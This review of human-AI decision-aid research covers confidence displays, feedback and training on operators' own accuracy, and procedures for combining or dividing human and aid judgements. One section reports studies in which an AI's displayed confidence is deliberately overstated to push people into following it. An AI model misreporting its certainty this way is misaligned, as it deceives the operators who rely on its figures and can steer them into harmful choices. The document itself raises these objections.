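Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested the effects of showing an aid's confidence and showing its reasoning separately. For each of 200 missions, 131 students chose the better of two uninhabited vehicles, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. An aid recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the display also showed how the aid had calculated each vehicle's scores and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew that these words meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right, and the aid was right at those rates.

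The explanations raised students' d′ from 1.81 to 2.15, made their correct decisions faster and reduced their perceived workload. They helped students accept good advice more often, but not reject bad advice. Confidence information had no overall effect on any measure. Average d′ was 1.98 with it and 1.99 without it.

The students did use the confidence information. For people with their sensitivity, the most accurate criteria would have been about −1.2 when the aid was highly confident and −0.2 when it was somewhat confident, where a negative value means a leaning towards accepting the advice. The students' criteria averaged −0.53 and −0.23, so they gave about the right weight to the less confident advice but shifted less than half as far as they should have for the highly confident advice. As a result, they were right on about 88% of the high-confidence missions, slightly less often than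 the aid. This resembles the disuse found with very reliable aids, and it occurred even though the students learned after every mission whether the aid had been right.

Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that confidence information may be more useful to people who have a second task. Someone who is also steering a vehicle or watching another screen must choose which recommendations to check, whereas someone with nothing else to do can check them all. In support, they point out that participants had a second task in two 2014 studies by Wiczorek, Manzey and colleagues, which found graded alarms better than two-message ones. The joystick experiment by Du and colleagues also fits this idea, since its predictive values mainly helped students decide when to look away from the joystick. But Tatasciore and colleagues did not vary the number of tasks, so the suggestion remains untested in their setting.

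The studies also differ in how often low-confidence advice was right. In 2006 McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots an aid for handling ice on an aircraft. Pilots who saw its changing confidence followed fewer wrong recommendations than those who knew only its overall reliability. Many of the pilots who saw its confidence rejected all low-confidence advice, which was a good strategy because that advice was right only 25% of the time. In the vehicle experiment, low-confidence advice was right 60% of the time, so rejecting all of it would have meant rejecting more good advice than bad.

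#### A graded alarm for baggage screening

A graded alarm can worsen performance if operators don't know how reliable its middle messages are. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had 18 students search X-ray images of bags, 30% of which contained a weapon or other forbidden item. Each student used both a two-message alarm and a four-message alarm, which were each right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the student's group.

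With the two-message alarm, students' sensitivity rose with the alarm's reliability and stayed above the alarm's own. With the four-message alarm, their sensitivity fell to a d′ of 1.87 at 90% reliability, compared with 2.56 for the alarm alone. At that setting, "Danger" was right on 24 of every 27 bags, but "Warning" was right on three of every seven. The students learned that "Warning" carried less confidence than "Danger", but that description doesn't reveal that most warnings were false.

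Only six students worked at each level of reliability, so this is weak evidence against graded alarms. Zhou also excluded one participant for being less accurate than the aid, which would make the remaining students look better compared with it. Still, operators need a separate count for each middle message, as they do for "target" and "no target".

### Rejecting confident accusations

People may reject an aid's confident judgment when accepting it means accusing someone. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 373 people who each judged ten written statements about events such as an operation or a car accident. Some statements were lies, told for instance to get more money from an insurer. A fictitious AI rated each statement on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants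 answered on an identical slider. One group knew the AI was 89% accurate, and the other knew it was 54% accurate.

The researchers had predicted that people would stay closer to the accurate AI's ratings when it was more confident, but people did not. When the AI classified a statement as a lie, participants in the 89% group rated the statement on average 17 points more truthful than the AI had. When it classified a statement as true, they rated it only about 3 points less truthful than the AI had. Across both groups, the more confident the AI was that a statement was a lie, the further participants departed from its rating.

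The accurate AI could tell truths from lies much better than the people it advised. If one true statement and one lie are chosen at random, the AI had a 90% chance of rating the true one as more truthful, while participants with its help had a 76% chance. The paper also calls these figures accuracy, but they are not the share of correct verdicts. If participants had only softened the AI's ratings without changing its verdicts, the figure could not have fallen that far, so they must have reversed many correct verdicts. With the 54% AI, participants scored 57%, which was not significantly better than the AI alone.

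Part of the link between the AI's confidence and how far people departed from its rating comes from the slider. Someone who ignored the AI and left the slider in the middle would be 5 points away from a rating of −5 and 45 points away from a rating of −45. When Loconte and colleagues measured the size of departures regardless of direction, it did not grow with confidence in the 89% group. So people did not follow the accurate AI more when it displayed higher confidence, but there is little evidence that they followed it less. The researchers also assigned confidence to statements at random, so the AI was right equally often at high and low confidence. The experiment therefore shows how people react to displayed confidence, but not whether confidence that tracked the AI's accuracy would help them.

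#### Was overconfidence the reason?

After the task, participants compared their own performance with the AI's on a scale from 1 (the AI is better) to 10 (they are better). Those with the 89% AI averaged 5.95, slightly in their own favour, although research has consistently found that people detect lies at about chance level. People who rated themselves more highly departed further from the AI's judgments (r = 0.34), but the ratings accounted for only about 12% of the variation, and controlling for them did not change the main results. Because the ratings came at the end, some participants may have been justifying their earlier choices.

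Overconfidence also doesn't explain why people resisted accusations more than reassurances, because a person who overrates their own judgement should discount both. Loconte and colleagues offer two other explanations. According to communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people assume that others are honest unless they have a reason for suspicion, and a high score with no explanation may not be enough. People may also hesitate to call someone a liar because a false accusation has negative social consequences.

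Both explanations fit the asymmetry, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. The instructions did not reveal how many statements were lies, so a participant who assumed that lies were rare had a sensible reason to doubt accusations. The social explanation works only if people carried over a habit from everyday life, because false accusations harmed nobody in the experiment. Neither explains why people also rated statements as less truthful than the AI did when the AI was sure they were true. A reluctance to use the ends of the slider, which the researchers also mention, could explain that.

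A designer could test these possibilities by telling some operators how common targets are and giving some an explanation for each alarm. If operators still overrule alarms far more often than all-clears, they may consider a false alarm worse than a miss, and the organisation may agree.

### Overstating confidence on purpose

If operators give confident advice too little weight, a designer could compensate by exaggerating the aid's confidence. Suppose an operator with a d′ of 1.8 always shifts their criterion half as far as they should. Doubling the logarithm of the displayed odds would cancel the error exactly, so the aid would display 94% (16 to 1) when its actual confidence was 80% (4 to 1). The team's accuracy on those cases would rise from 86.0% to 87.2%. But if the operator already used the scores correctly, the exaggeration would lower the team's accuracy from 87.2% to 84.6%, a larger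 change than the gain in the first case.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried a version of this. They first recorded how people changed their answers after seeing advice on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing incomes from census data. The advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, which stood in for an AI and was roughly calibrated. The researchers then used a statistical model of people's behaviour to find how much exaggerating the advice's confidence, without changing the recommended answer, would make final answers most accurate.

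In a new experiment, 50 people on each task saw either the algorithm's original confidence or an exaggerated version. Exaggerating the confidence improved accuracy by about 2% to 6%, depending on the task, according to the Stanford HAI (2022) article *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*. People had tended to ignore advice given with 60% to 70% confidence and to change their answers when it rose to 80% or 90%. The benefit was larger for paintings and cities, where the advice was right about 90% and 87% of the time, than for the other two tasks, where it was right 78% of the time. British participants also did better with exaggerated confidence on the two tasks they tried.

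Li and colleagues found the opposite, that overstated confidence reduced people's gains. The smaller gap in accuracy between their AI and the people it advised may explain this. Their AI was right 70% of the time and people scored about 65% alone, so pushing people to follow it more often meant giving up many correct answers. On the paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time and people scored 64% alone, so almost any push towards the advice would help.

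The most obvious objection is that the display is false. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead the user and say it is currently unsuitable for practical use. James Zou, the senior researcher, argued in the Stanford article that well-calibrated advice can't prevent bad outcomes either if people ignore it. That is a fair point about accuracy, but an officer who detains a traveller because the screen showed 94% may later have to justify the decision, and the organisation would know that the real figure was 80%. Li and colleagues also warn that someone with an interest in the outcome could use the same technique to steer people into choices that harm them.

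Exaggeration may also stop working once operators discover it. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave participants no feedback on individual questions, so participants had little chance to notice the exaggeration. They also did not study how people would adapt over time. Operators who learn the outcomes of their cases might start to discount the scores, and Li and colleagues' second experiment suggests that they would come to doubt the verdicts too. High displayed confidence could also make operators more confident in themselves, which would counteract the intended effect.

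A designer who wants operators to follow strong advice more often could instead display the true score with an instruction, such as "Accept unless you can point to a specific difference between the faces". This would encourage the same behavior without misinforming operators, though the designer would have to test whether it works as well.

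## Giving operators feedback and training on their own accuracy

Telling operators how reliable an aid is does not change how accurate they think they are. An organisation can try to correct their self-assessment by showing them how often they are right. Direct evidence that this helps people use an aid better is more limited than the idea's popularity suggests, partly because feedback also teaches people the task.

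### What operators can learn from feedback

Suppose Ana, from the ten-case example, works with an aid that is right 85% of the time. Her organisation could give her feedback in four ways.

| Kind of feedback | What Ana would see | What she could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong after every case | "Wrong" on pairs 4, 7, 8 and 10 | Which faces mislead her and, if she keeps count, how often she is wrong |
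| A score after a block of cases | "You got 6 of 10 right" | Her overall accuracy |
| A comparison with the aid | "You got 6 right and the software got 9" | Which of them is right more often |
| Practice in stating confidence | "When you said 90%, you were right 75% of the time" | How far she can rely on feeling sure |

If Ana knows only that she scored 60%, she may still overrule the aid whenever she feels sure. From the last kind of feedback, she learns that an aid with 85% accuracy is more accurate than she is even when she feels sure.

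Feedback after every case is the easiest kind to provide in an experiment, but it does little to show operators whether 70% or 90% was the right level of confidence, because a single answer is either right or wrong. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, a 2026 experiment, 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed a cancerous type. They saw the right answer after each of the first 100 images. Judging from the published calibration curve, answers given with 90% confidence in those trials were right only about 65% of the time. Two of the three groups were about as badly calibrated on a later test. Bartlett and McCarley's participants also learned the right answer after every trial and still gave the aid too little weight, although feedback did help Wiczorek and Meyer's quality inspectors.

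A score after each block of trials saves operators from keeping count. But it may not change what they do, since most students in the soldier-detection study chose to rely on themselves even after learning that the detector was far more accurate.

### Scores shown beside the algorithm's

Three experiments with students in Sydney tested whether people would use an algorithm selectively if they knew its accuracy and their own. The main task was to say whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. The algorithm was right 70% of the time on both easy and hard images, and the researchers told the students this. Without help, the students were right more than 90% of the time on easy images but barely better than chance on hard ones. They should therefore have ignored the algorithm on easy images and followed it on hard ones.

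In the first experiment, 55 students judged mammograms and 32 judged dots. An algorithm's recommendations appeared automatically on some images. Students' accuracy on easy images stayed at around 90%, which means they overruled most of the algorithm's mistakes there. On hard images with a recommendation, they were right about 60% of the time, 10 percentage points below the algorithm's accuracy.

In the second experiment, 162 students had to press a key and wait one second to see the algorithm's recommendation. They asked for it on 8% of easy images and 30% of hard ones, or 40% of hard ones if they had practised on hard images beforehand. Half the students also saw their scores for easy and hard images after each block, but this made no overall difference to how often they asked. Among students who had not practised on hard images, those who saw their scores asked less often (on 15% of all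 images, against 24%). They may have used the scores to track their own progress rather than to compare themselves with the algorithm.

In the third experiment, 65 students practised on hard images and then saw the algorithm's scores beside their own. The researchers also told about half of them that following the algorithm on every hard image would give them 70% accuracy. Those students asked for help on 56% of hard images and the others on 47%, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy on hard images was 65% for the students who were told and 63% for the others, compared with 52% during practice.

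People learned where the algorithm was useful but still asked for it in only about half the cases where they should have. Overconfidence doesn't explain this well, because they had just seen that their own accuracy was close to chance. Some students said they wanted to compete with the algorithm. The payment scheme gave them little reason not to, since the full bonus required more than 65% accuracy on hard images in only two of the six blocks.

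### A tutorial for people who overrate themselves

Feedback might help only overconfident people, in which case an average over everyone would hide the benefit. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested for this with 249 people who answered multiple-choice questions about the logic of short arguments. Participants answered each question, saw advice from an AI that was right on four of every six questions, and answered again. After the first six questions, they estimated how many of their final answers were right.

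About half the participants then took a four-question tutorial, which showed them the correct answers and explained any mistakes they made. The rest answered the same four questions without feedback. Everyone then answered six more questions. The table covers the 87 people who took the tutorial after misjudging their first score.

| | Before the tutorial | After the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| **50 people who had overrated themselves** | | |
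| Final answers right | 46% | 51% |
| Right after first disagreeing with the AI | 27% | 41% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | 31% | 36% |
| **37 people who had underrated themselves** | | |
| Final answers right | 73% | 55% |
| Right after first disagreeing with the AI | 68% | 44% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | 47% | 48% |

The gains among people who had overrated themselves did not reach the study's threshold for significance, but the losses among those who had underrated themselves clearly did. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial led some of the second group to overestimate their ability, or made them less willing to rely on the AI by showing them its mistakes.

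Luck could produce a similar table without any tutorial. As with the Dunning-Kruger effect, people who did badly on the first six questions by chance would look overconfident, and their scores would tend to rise on the next six. If all the participants had been equally able, their scores over both sets would have had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points from chance alone, and the actual figure was 16. Both groups also finished close to the overall average of 57%, as they would if luck had separated them.

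A fair test would compare these people with others who had misjudged themselves to the same degree but got no feedback. The study's closest comparison was between everyone who had the tutorial and everyone who didn't, and there was no significant difference in accuracy or reliance. The apparent improvement in self-knowledge has the same weakness. The average error in people's estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14, but that analysis left out anyone whose first estimate was exactly right, so the average would probably have fallen anyway.

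The study also found that people who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people who estimated their score correctly. Overconfidence may cause this disuse, but ignoring the AI may also cause the overestimates, because people were estimating the scores they achieved with its advice. For example, someone who expects four right answers but gets three because they rejected a piece of good advice has overestimated their score.

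### Correcting confidence case by case

*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) is the closest to a direct test of the causal claim. Ma, Shi and colleagues trained people to state their confidence accurately, then observed how they used advice. Participants guessed whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age and occupation.

The researchers began with 94 people who had no such training. Those with worse calibration were wrong more often, both when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). Less accurate people tend to be worse calibrated and to make more errors of every kind, so these correlations alone are weak evidence about how people rely on the AI.

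A second study compared three ways of improving calibration, with 241 people and no AI:

- Some people had to say why their answer might be wrong before they stated their confidence.
- Some bet up to ten coins on each answer.
- Some first judged 20 cases with feedback. After each one they saw the right answer and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident, and at the end they saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy.

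Calibration improved both when people looked for reasons they might be wrong and when they got feedback, but looking for reasons was more mentally demanding. Betting did not improve calibration significantly. Ma and colleagues suspect that the coins were worth too little, but the betting rule was also poor. A correct bet won as many coins as a wrong one lost, so anyone more than 50% sure did best to bet all ten, whether they were 60% or 95% sure. People who got no help thought their confidence was more appropriate than people in the two successful groups thought theirs was, although it was actually less appropriate.

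The third study added an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. Of the 117 participants, 57 received the feedback training first and 60 did not. Trained participants were better calibrated. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often chose the answer given with more confidence, whether it was their own or the AI's. Their final answers were also wrong less often when the AI was right, and their final accuracy was higher.

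This is encouraging for anyone designing a training course, but it doesn't isolate the effect of overconfidence. Trained participants had seen the answers to 20 more cases, and they were better at the task before they saw any advice (78% right, already above the AI). That alone would reduce the errors they made when the AI was right. Two people who both switch to the AI's answer in 27% of disagreements, the rate Ma and colleagues report for the trained group, would still have different error rates if one was better at the task. On cases the AI gets right, someone who is right 70% of the time without advice would finish with about 22% wrong, and someone who is right 78% of the time would finish with about 16% wrong.

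The measures less sensitive to unaided skill showed no significant change. Trained participants did not switch to the AI more often and were not significantly more accurate after an initial disagreement. They also made more errors than the untrained group on cases where the AI's confidence was misleading. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could give a control group the same 20 cases with the answers but no feedback on their own confidence.

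Later research mostly adds correlations. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that each extra point of initial confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting an AI's conflicting recommendation, but confident people may have had good reason for their confidence. Martin found that better-calibrated radiologists gained slightly more from AI, but the link was no longer significant (p = 0.24) when he used the same kind of calibration measure as Ma and colleagues.

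### Working with the aid can change self-confidence again

Even successful training may wear off once people start using the aid. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people judged incomes in three sets of 40 cases, first alone, then with an AI, then alone again. The AI's accuracy and average confidence were both 80%. Without the AI, participants were right about 64% of the time.

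While people worked with the AI, their average confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's, and it was still closer in the last 40 cases than at the start. This happened even when the AI made every decision and people only watched. The change harmed most participants. During the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence took them further from their true accuracy. Only 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, and would have benefited from the change.

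Learning the right answer after every case weakened the effect. Among people who got this feedback, confidence was no longer significantly closer to the AI's in the last stage than in the first. The study had no group that worked without an AI throughout, so practice may account for part of the change. The last stage also came immediately after the one before it, so it is unclear whether the effect would last until the next day.

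Besides displayed confidence, receiving advice may itself affect people's confidence in themselves. In the second experiment of *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, participants were randomly assigned to receive advice or not, and those who received it gained more confidence in themselves. In the first experiment, participants could decline the advice, and those who declined it gained more. The second experiment is better evidence of cause and effect because assignment was random.

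Trainers might be able to use the same tendency to make people more cautious. In the blood cell experiment, after the 100 cases with answers, participants practised on 100 more while seeing the output of an AI that was about 94% accurate. One group saw probabilities that were lower than the AI's accuracy justified. When these people later worked alone, the answers they gave with 90% confidence were right about 77% of the time, up from 65%. Showing accurate probabilities did not help, probably because an AI that accurate is nearly always close to certain, so novices see no examples of uncertainty.

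In the contingent-criterion model, that change corresponds to believing one's d′ to be 1.8 times its true value instead of 3.4 times. For the operator in the earlier examples, working with an aid that is 90% accurate, team accuracy would rise from about 88% to about 91%. The experiment did not test whether participants then used advice better, and they became more cautious in general without learning which cells were hard. People also follow an aid too little while its displayed confidence is understated, so this kind of display belongs in training, with an explanation. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* warns against covertly misreporting an AI's uncertainty.

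### When the job does not reveal the truth

An officer who stops a traveller may find out whether the suspicion was correct, but an impostor who gets through says nothing.

Partial feedback of this kind can be worse than none. Suppose an officer correctly judges 82% of impostors and 82% of rightful holders at a checkpoint where 1 traveller in 100 is an impostor. Out of 1,000 travellers, the officer would stop about eight impostors and 180 rightful holders, and miss about two impostors. The officer would learn that about 96% of their suspicions were wrong, but never hear about the misses. The obvious conclusion is to stop fewer people, which may or may not be right and has little to do with how well the officer can tell impostors from rightful holders.

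Learning is also slow when targets are rare. If 1 traveller in 1,000 is an impostor, an officer who checks 200 people a day will need about two years to get feedback on 100 impostors, even if someone identifies every one.

Feedback also exposes the aid's errors, and an obvious error can destroy trust. In the Sydney test, however, among 73 students who asked for help on easy images early on, those who saw the algorithm make more mistakes did not later use it less on hard images. They knew from the start that it would be wrong 30% of the time. It therefore seems sensible to give operators the reliability figures before the training cases, and to choose cases on which the aid fails about as often as it does at work. He and colleagues used a tutorial in which the AI got two of four questions wrong, which made it look less accurate than it was.

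### Test cases with known answers

An organisation can make up for the lack of feedback by mixing test cases into ordinary work. The operator judges each one as usual, then the screen shows that it was a test and gives the correct answer. This suits officers who monitor electronic gates or read scans. It is much harder at a counter, where the organisation would have to send someone with another person's passport.

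A test with only a few cases can mislead operators about their own accuracy. Suppose an operator working alone is right 80% of the time, the aid is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Test cases | Chance that the operator ties with or beats the aid | Margin of error around the operator's 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | ±18 points |
| 50 | 10% | ±11 points |
| 100 | 3% | ±8 points |
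| 200 | Less than 1% | ±6 points |

After 20 cases, feedback would give a quarter of such operators evidence that they were at least as accurate as the aid, which would strengthen the overconfidence that the feedback was meant to correct.

About 100 cases are enough to test whether an operator is less accurate than the aid, if the organisation already knows the aid's accuracy from a larger test. Suppose the aid is right 90% of the time. An operator who is equally accurate has only about a 2% chance of making 17 or more errors in 100 cases, while one who is right 80% of the time has about an 81% chance. Seventeen errors is therefore a reasonable threshold for concluding that the operator is less accurate than the aid. If the organisation has to measure the aid on the same cases, it needs about 200 for a similar chance of detecting the difference. It also needs about 200 cases, 100 of them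 targets, to check the operator's hit rate and false-alarm rate separately.

An operator who handles 200 cases a day, one in 50 of which is a test, would complete 100 tests in 25 working days. Waiting until then to report the score would be better than reporting it every week.

The tests have to measure operators' accuracy without the aid, so the screen must hide the aid's result until the operator has answered. If the screen hid the result only during tests, operators would soon recognise the tests, so it should also hide the result on some ordinary cases. Easy tests would inflate operators' confidence, as easy practice did for the students in Van Marcke et al.'s study.

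Adding test targets makes targets more common. At a checkpoint where 1 traveller in 1,000 is an impostor, if 1 case in 50 were a test and half the tests showed impostors, operators would see about 11 impostors per 1,000 cases instead of 1. They would have good reason to become more suspicious, and some of that suspicion would fall on real travellers. A separate test session avoids this problem, though operators may look harder when they know someone is testing them.

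When the results are ready, the most useful figure may be what happened when the operator and the aid disagreed. For the operator in the table, a typical report on 100 cases would read:

> Working alone, you got 80 cases right, and the software got 90 right. You disagreed with the software on 26 cases. It was right on 18 of them and you were right on 8.

This corrects the operator's view of both the software and themselves. The eight cases are worth reviewing with them, because those are the ones where the software needed an operator.

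## Deciding who judges first and who has the final say

Some operators keep overruling a good aid too often even after learning their own accuracy and the aid's. An organisation can then change the procedure instead of the operators' beliefs. It can decide when operators see the aid's result, which cases they judge, whether a formula determines the final decision, and whether anyone may overrule the aid.

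### Seeing the aid's verdict before or after judging

Dzindolet and colleagues compared two versions of the soldier-detection task. In one, students saw the contrast detector's answer before giving their own, and knew it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on their group. They were wrong on 27% of the slides the detector got wrong and 13% of those it got right, which Dzindolet and colleagues took as a sign of misuse. In the other version, students answered first, and most later chose to be paid based on their own decisions even when the detector had done far better.

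The proposed explanation is automation bias, which the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka describe as using a machine's output as a shortcut in place of careful searching. People who answer before seeing the output can't use it as a shortcut to that answer.

But the two versions also measured reliance differently. The first counted errors on each slide, while the second recorded a single choice about payment, and students could not change an answer after seeing the verdict. The difference in results may come from the measure rather than the order.

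The evidence of misuse is also doubtful, because even an operator who gives a good aid the right weight will share many of its errors. If the students' figures are ordinary error rates, then under the contingent-criterion model the students shifted their criterion by about 0.26. The best shift for people of their ability was about 0.2 with the 60% aid, 0.6 with the 75% aid and 1.3 with the 90% aid. The figures pool all three groups, but they suggest that students with the better aids gave them too little weight, even though they saw the aid's verdict first.

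*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people were less likely to rely uncritically on AI advice if they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. Deciding first would help a team that follows its aid too closely, but it might harm one that already overrules a good aid, if people defend their first answers. An organisation can test this by randomly assigning people to decide before or after seeing the advice, and measuring team accuracy the same way in both groups.

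One clear advantage of judging first is that it leaves a record of the operator's unaided judgement, which a formula can then combine with the aid's.

### Letting a formula combine the two judgements

Carragher and colleagues cite face recognition studies by O'Toole and colleagues in 2007 and Phillips and colleagues in 2018, which suggested that combining the independent decisions of people and algorithms could improve accuracy significantly. Experiments in which people see the algorithm's decision before making their own have not produced such large gains.

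*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple formula for doing this, which works as follows for a pair of faces.

1. The operator and the aid each answer and state their confidence, without seeing the other's answer.
2. Each confidence becomes a number, with a plus sign for "different" and a minus sign for "same".
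3. The formula multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, along with a constant that allows for one answer being more common.
4. If the total is above zero, the team's answer is "different".

The total, E, also gives the probability that "different" is right, 1/(1 + e^(−E)). Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the weights that best predict the right answers in past cases.

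Suppose an operator's answer is "different" with 90% confidence and the aid's answer is "same" with 80% confidence. Yáñez and colleagues used whatever confidence scale each person or machine supplied, but the logarithm of the odds is easier to follow here. The operator's odds are 9 to 1 for "different" and the aid's are 4 to 1 for "same", so their log odds of "different" are +2.20 and −1.39. If both are well calibrated and their errors are independent, each should have a weight of 1.

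If the operator, like Ana in the ten-case example, is right 75% of the time when they say they are 90% sure, their evidence is worth only half as much.

| | Operator | Aid | Total | Probability of "different" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's rating is accurate | +2.20 | −1.39 | +0.81 | 69% |
| Operator's rating is too high, and the formula halves it | +1.10 | −1.39 | −0.29 | 43% |

A formula that treated an overconfident operator's stated confidence as accurate would overrule the aid when it shouldn't. If the operator exaggerates the log odds by the same factor at every level of confidence, a formula fitted to their past answers would give those answers a weight of 0.5.

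This kind of overconfidence makes the operator in the contingent-criterion model shift their criterion too little. For the operator in the earlier examples who overrates their d′ by a factor of 2.18, a formula that gave their ratings a weight of 0.46 would raise team accuracy from 89.8% to the benchmark of 92.2%, without changing what the operator believes. The weight doesn't have to be exact. One that was 40% too high would lower accuracy by only about half a percentage point, and a couple of hundred test cases would usually be enough to estimate the weight more closely than that.

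Overconfidence is harder to correct when it varies between ratings. Suppose an operator uses two ratings equally often and is right 80% of the time when they say 99%, and 60% of the time when they say 60%. The regression has to give both ratings the same weight, about 0.3. This corrects the inflated 99%, but it also makes the formula treat an accurate 60% as about 53%. Recalibrating the ratings before fitting the weights solves this problem. Each rating is replaced with the share of past answers at that rating that were right, so the 99% becomes 80%, the 60% stays the same, and a weight of 1 is right for both.

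#### What the formula achieved

Yáñez and colleagues tested the formula on two existing datasets. In the first, 145 people and five image classifiers had sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. On the most distorted photographs, most of the classifiers were more accurate than people, but adding a person improved every team of one or two classifiers.

In the second, 171 neuroscience experts and three language models had judged which of two summaries of a study gave its real results. The experts were right about 70% of the time, and the models were right more often. Adding an expert improved the accuracy of all seven possible teams of models. Yáñez and colleagues always tested the formula on cases they had not used to set the weights.

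Confidence ratings made a difference only in the second task. When the formula ignored them and counted only the answers, adding an expert no longer reliably helped, whereas on the photographs, teams with a person did just as well without the ratings. The experts' ratings were informative, since the experts were right 63% of the time when their confidence was low, 67% when it was moderate and 82% when it was high.

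Yáñez and colleagues also tried a version that could shrink the differences between a team member's ratings if that member's confidence meant little. This didn't change the experts' results. It was a weak test of recalibration, because each expert judged only three cases and the formula used one weight for all the experts, so it couldn't correct the most overconfident ones. An organisation whose operators judge hundreds of cases could give each operator a separate weight.

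It would have to keep checking those weights, though, because operators who discover that a formula is discounting them may start to exaggerate their confidence to compensate.

### Dividing the cases

An organisation can let the aid decide the cases where it is confident and give people the rest, instead of combining two judgements on every case. In theory this loses very little accuracy. Take the earlier aid whose confidence is 99% on half its cases and 60% on the other half. If it decides the first half alone, and an operator who is right 82% of the time decides the second half without seeing the aid's verdict, the team is right on 90.3% of cases. The best possible use of the displayed confidence would give 90.6%, and an overconfident operator using it would do slightly worse than 90.3%.

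Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this approach on fact-checking. They used 1,918 sentences written by Google's AI model Gemini, each either accurate or inaccurate. A second AI system searched the web for evidence and judged each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the most common answer, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave that answer. People recruited online judged the same sentences.

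| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, individually | 75.1% |
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people voting on the 280 sentences where it was least confident | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

Dividing the cases helped because the AI's accuracy fell further than people's on the 280 difficult sentences. The AI was right on 60.5% of them, and the majority judgment of people was right on 71.3%. The researchers chose the dividing line, 62% confidence, after seeing which values worked best, so the gain may be slightly exaggerated. But dividing the cases at a range of other values was also more accurate than using the AI alone.

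The published percentages imply that the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences where it was confident. No person would have seen those sentences. An organisation that divides its cases this way should therefore also have people check a random sample of the confident cases, to find out what the AI gets wrong.

#### Which help led to overreliance

People who judge the difficult cases may still want help from the aid. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance, with a different group of people for each.

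People who saw the AI's verdict with its reasoning and evidence were right on about 85% of the difficult sentences that the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71% for people without help. But on the sentences that the AI had got wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. So did people who saw the verdict with only a confidence score. People who saw the verdict alone did not do significantly worse.

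The most useful form of assistance showed only the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its conclusions. Accuracy rose from 71% to 79% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 64% compared with 62%, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing two opposing AI arguments, or search results without selected quotations, made no significant difference either way.

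The benefit disappeared in a later round, when people from the same pool had more practice. Those without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Seeing the evidence no longer improved accuracy, and the fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, reduced it. Dividing the cases still worked, reaching 90.3% accuracy when people had no assistance. Practice may also explain part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because Jain and colleagues compared people who saw the evidence, and who could have taken part in earlier rounds, with people from the first round.

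Checking facts is not a perceptual task, and few clues in a photograph can settle a question the way a quotation from a website can. A similar display for face matching might mark the features worth comparing without giving a verdict, but this experiment can't show whether that would work.

### Choosing operators who use the aid well

Some people seem to use an aid very well without any change in procedure. In the experiment by Carragher and colleagues, participants as a group scored below their 95% accurate aid, but 22 of the 160 scored 97.5% and 15 scored 100%. To score 100% on the 40 pairs, a participant had to correct both of the aid's errors and accept its other 38 answers.

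Luck can explain some of these scores but not all. If every participant had been equally good at using the aid, the published averages imply that only about three would have been perfect. So people do differ. But if they differ by as much as the spread of scores suggests, a participant who scored 100% would average about 97% on further tests, and only about one in three would be perfect again. (These are rough estimates, because they treat most of the pairs as equally hard.)

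Operators like these would be valuable, since even 97% is better than the aid, but they are hard to find. The 74 participants who matched or beat the aid had been more accurate alone than the others (86% against 79%). However, unaided accuracy was about the same for those who scored 95%, 97.5% and 100% with the aid, so it doesn't identify the very best.

An organisation should therefore test applicants with the aid they will use, then retest the top scorers on new cases to remove those who were lucky. The test should include many cases that the aid gets wrong. Of the 37 participants who scored exactly 95%, eight had copied every verdict, while another eight had corrected both of the aid's errors but overruled two of its correct verdicts. These two groups need different training even though their scores are the same.

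### Removing the override

If the aid is far better than its operators, the most accurate policy may be to stop them from overruling it. In Carragher and Hancock's Experiment 1a, this would have raised accuracy by 14 percentage points.

The case gets stronger as aids improve. Carragher and colleagues note that many leading face recognition algorithms are more than 99.9% accurate on standard sets of high-quality images, though those sets may include many pairs that are easier than the ones researchers choose when testing people. If an aid were right 99.9% of the time, an operator with a d′ of 1.8 who used it perfectly would, in a million cases, correct about two of the aid's 1,000 errors and overrule about one correct verdict. An operator who overruled 1% of the aid's correct verdicts would add nearly 10,000 errors.

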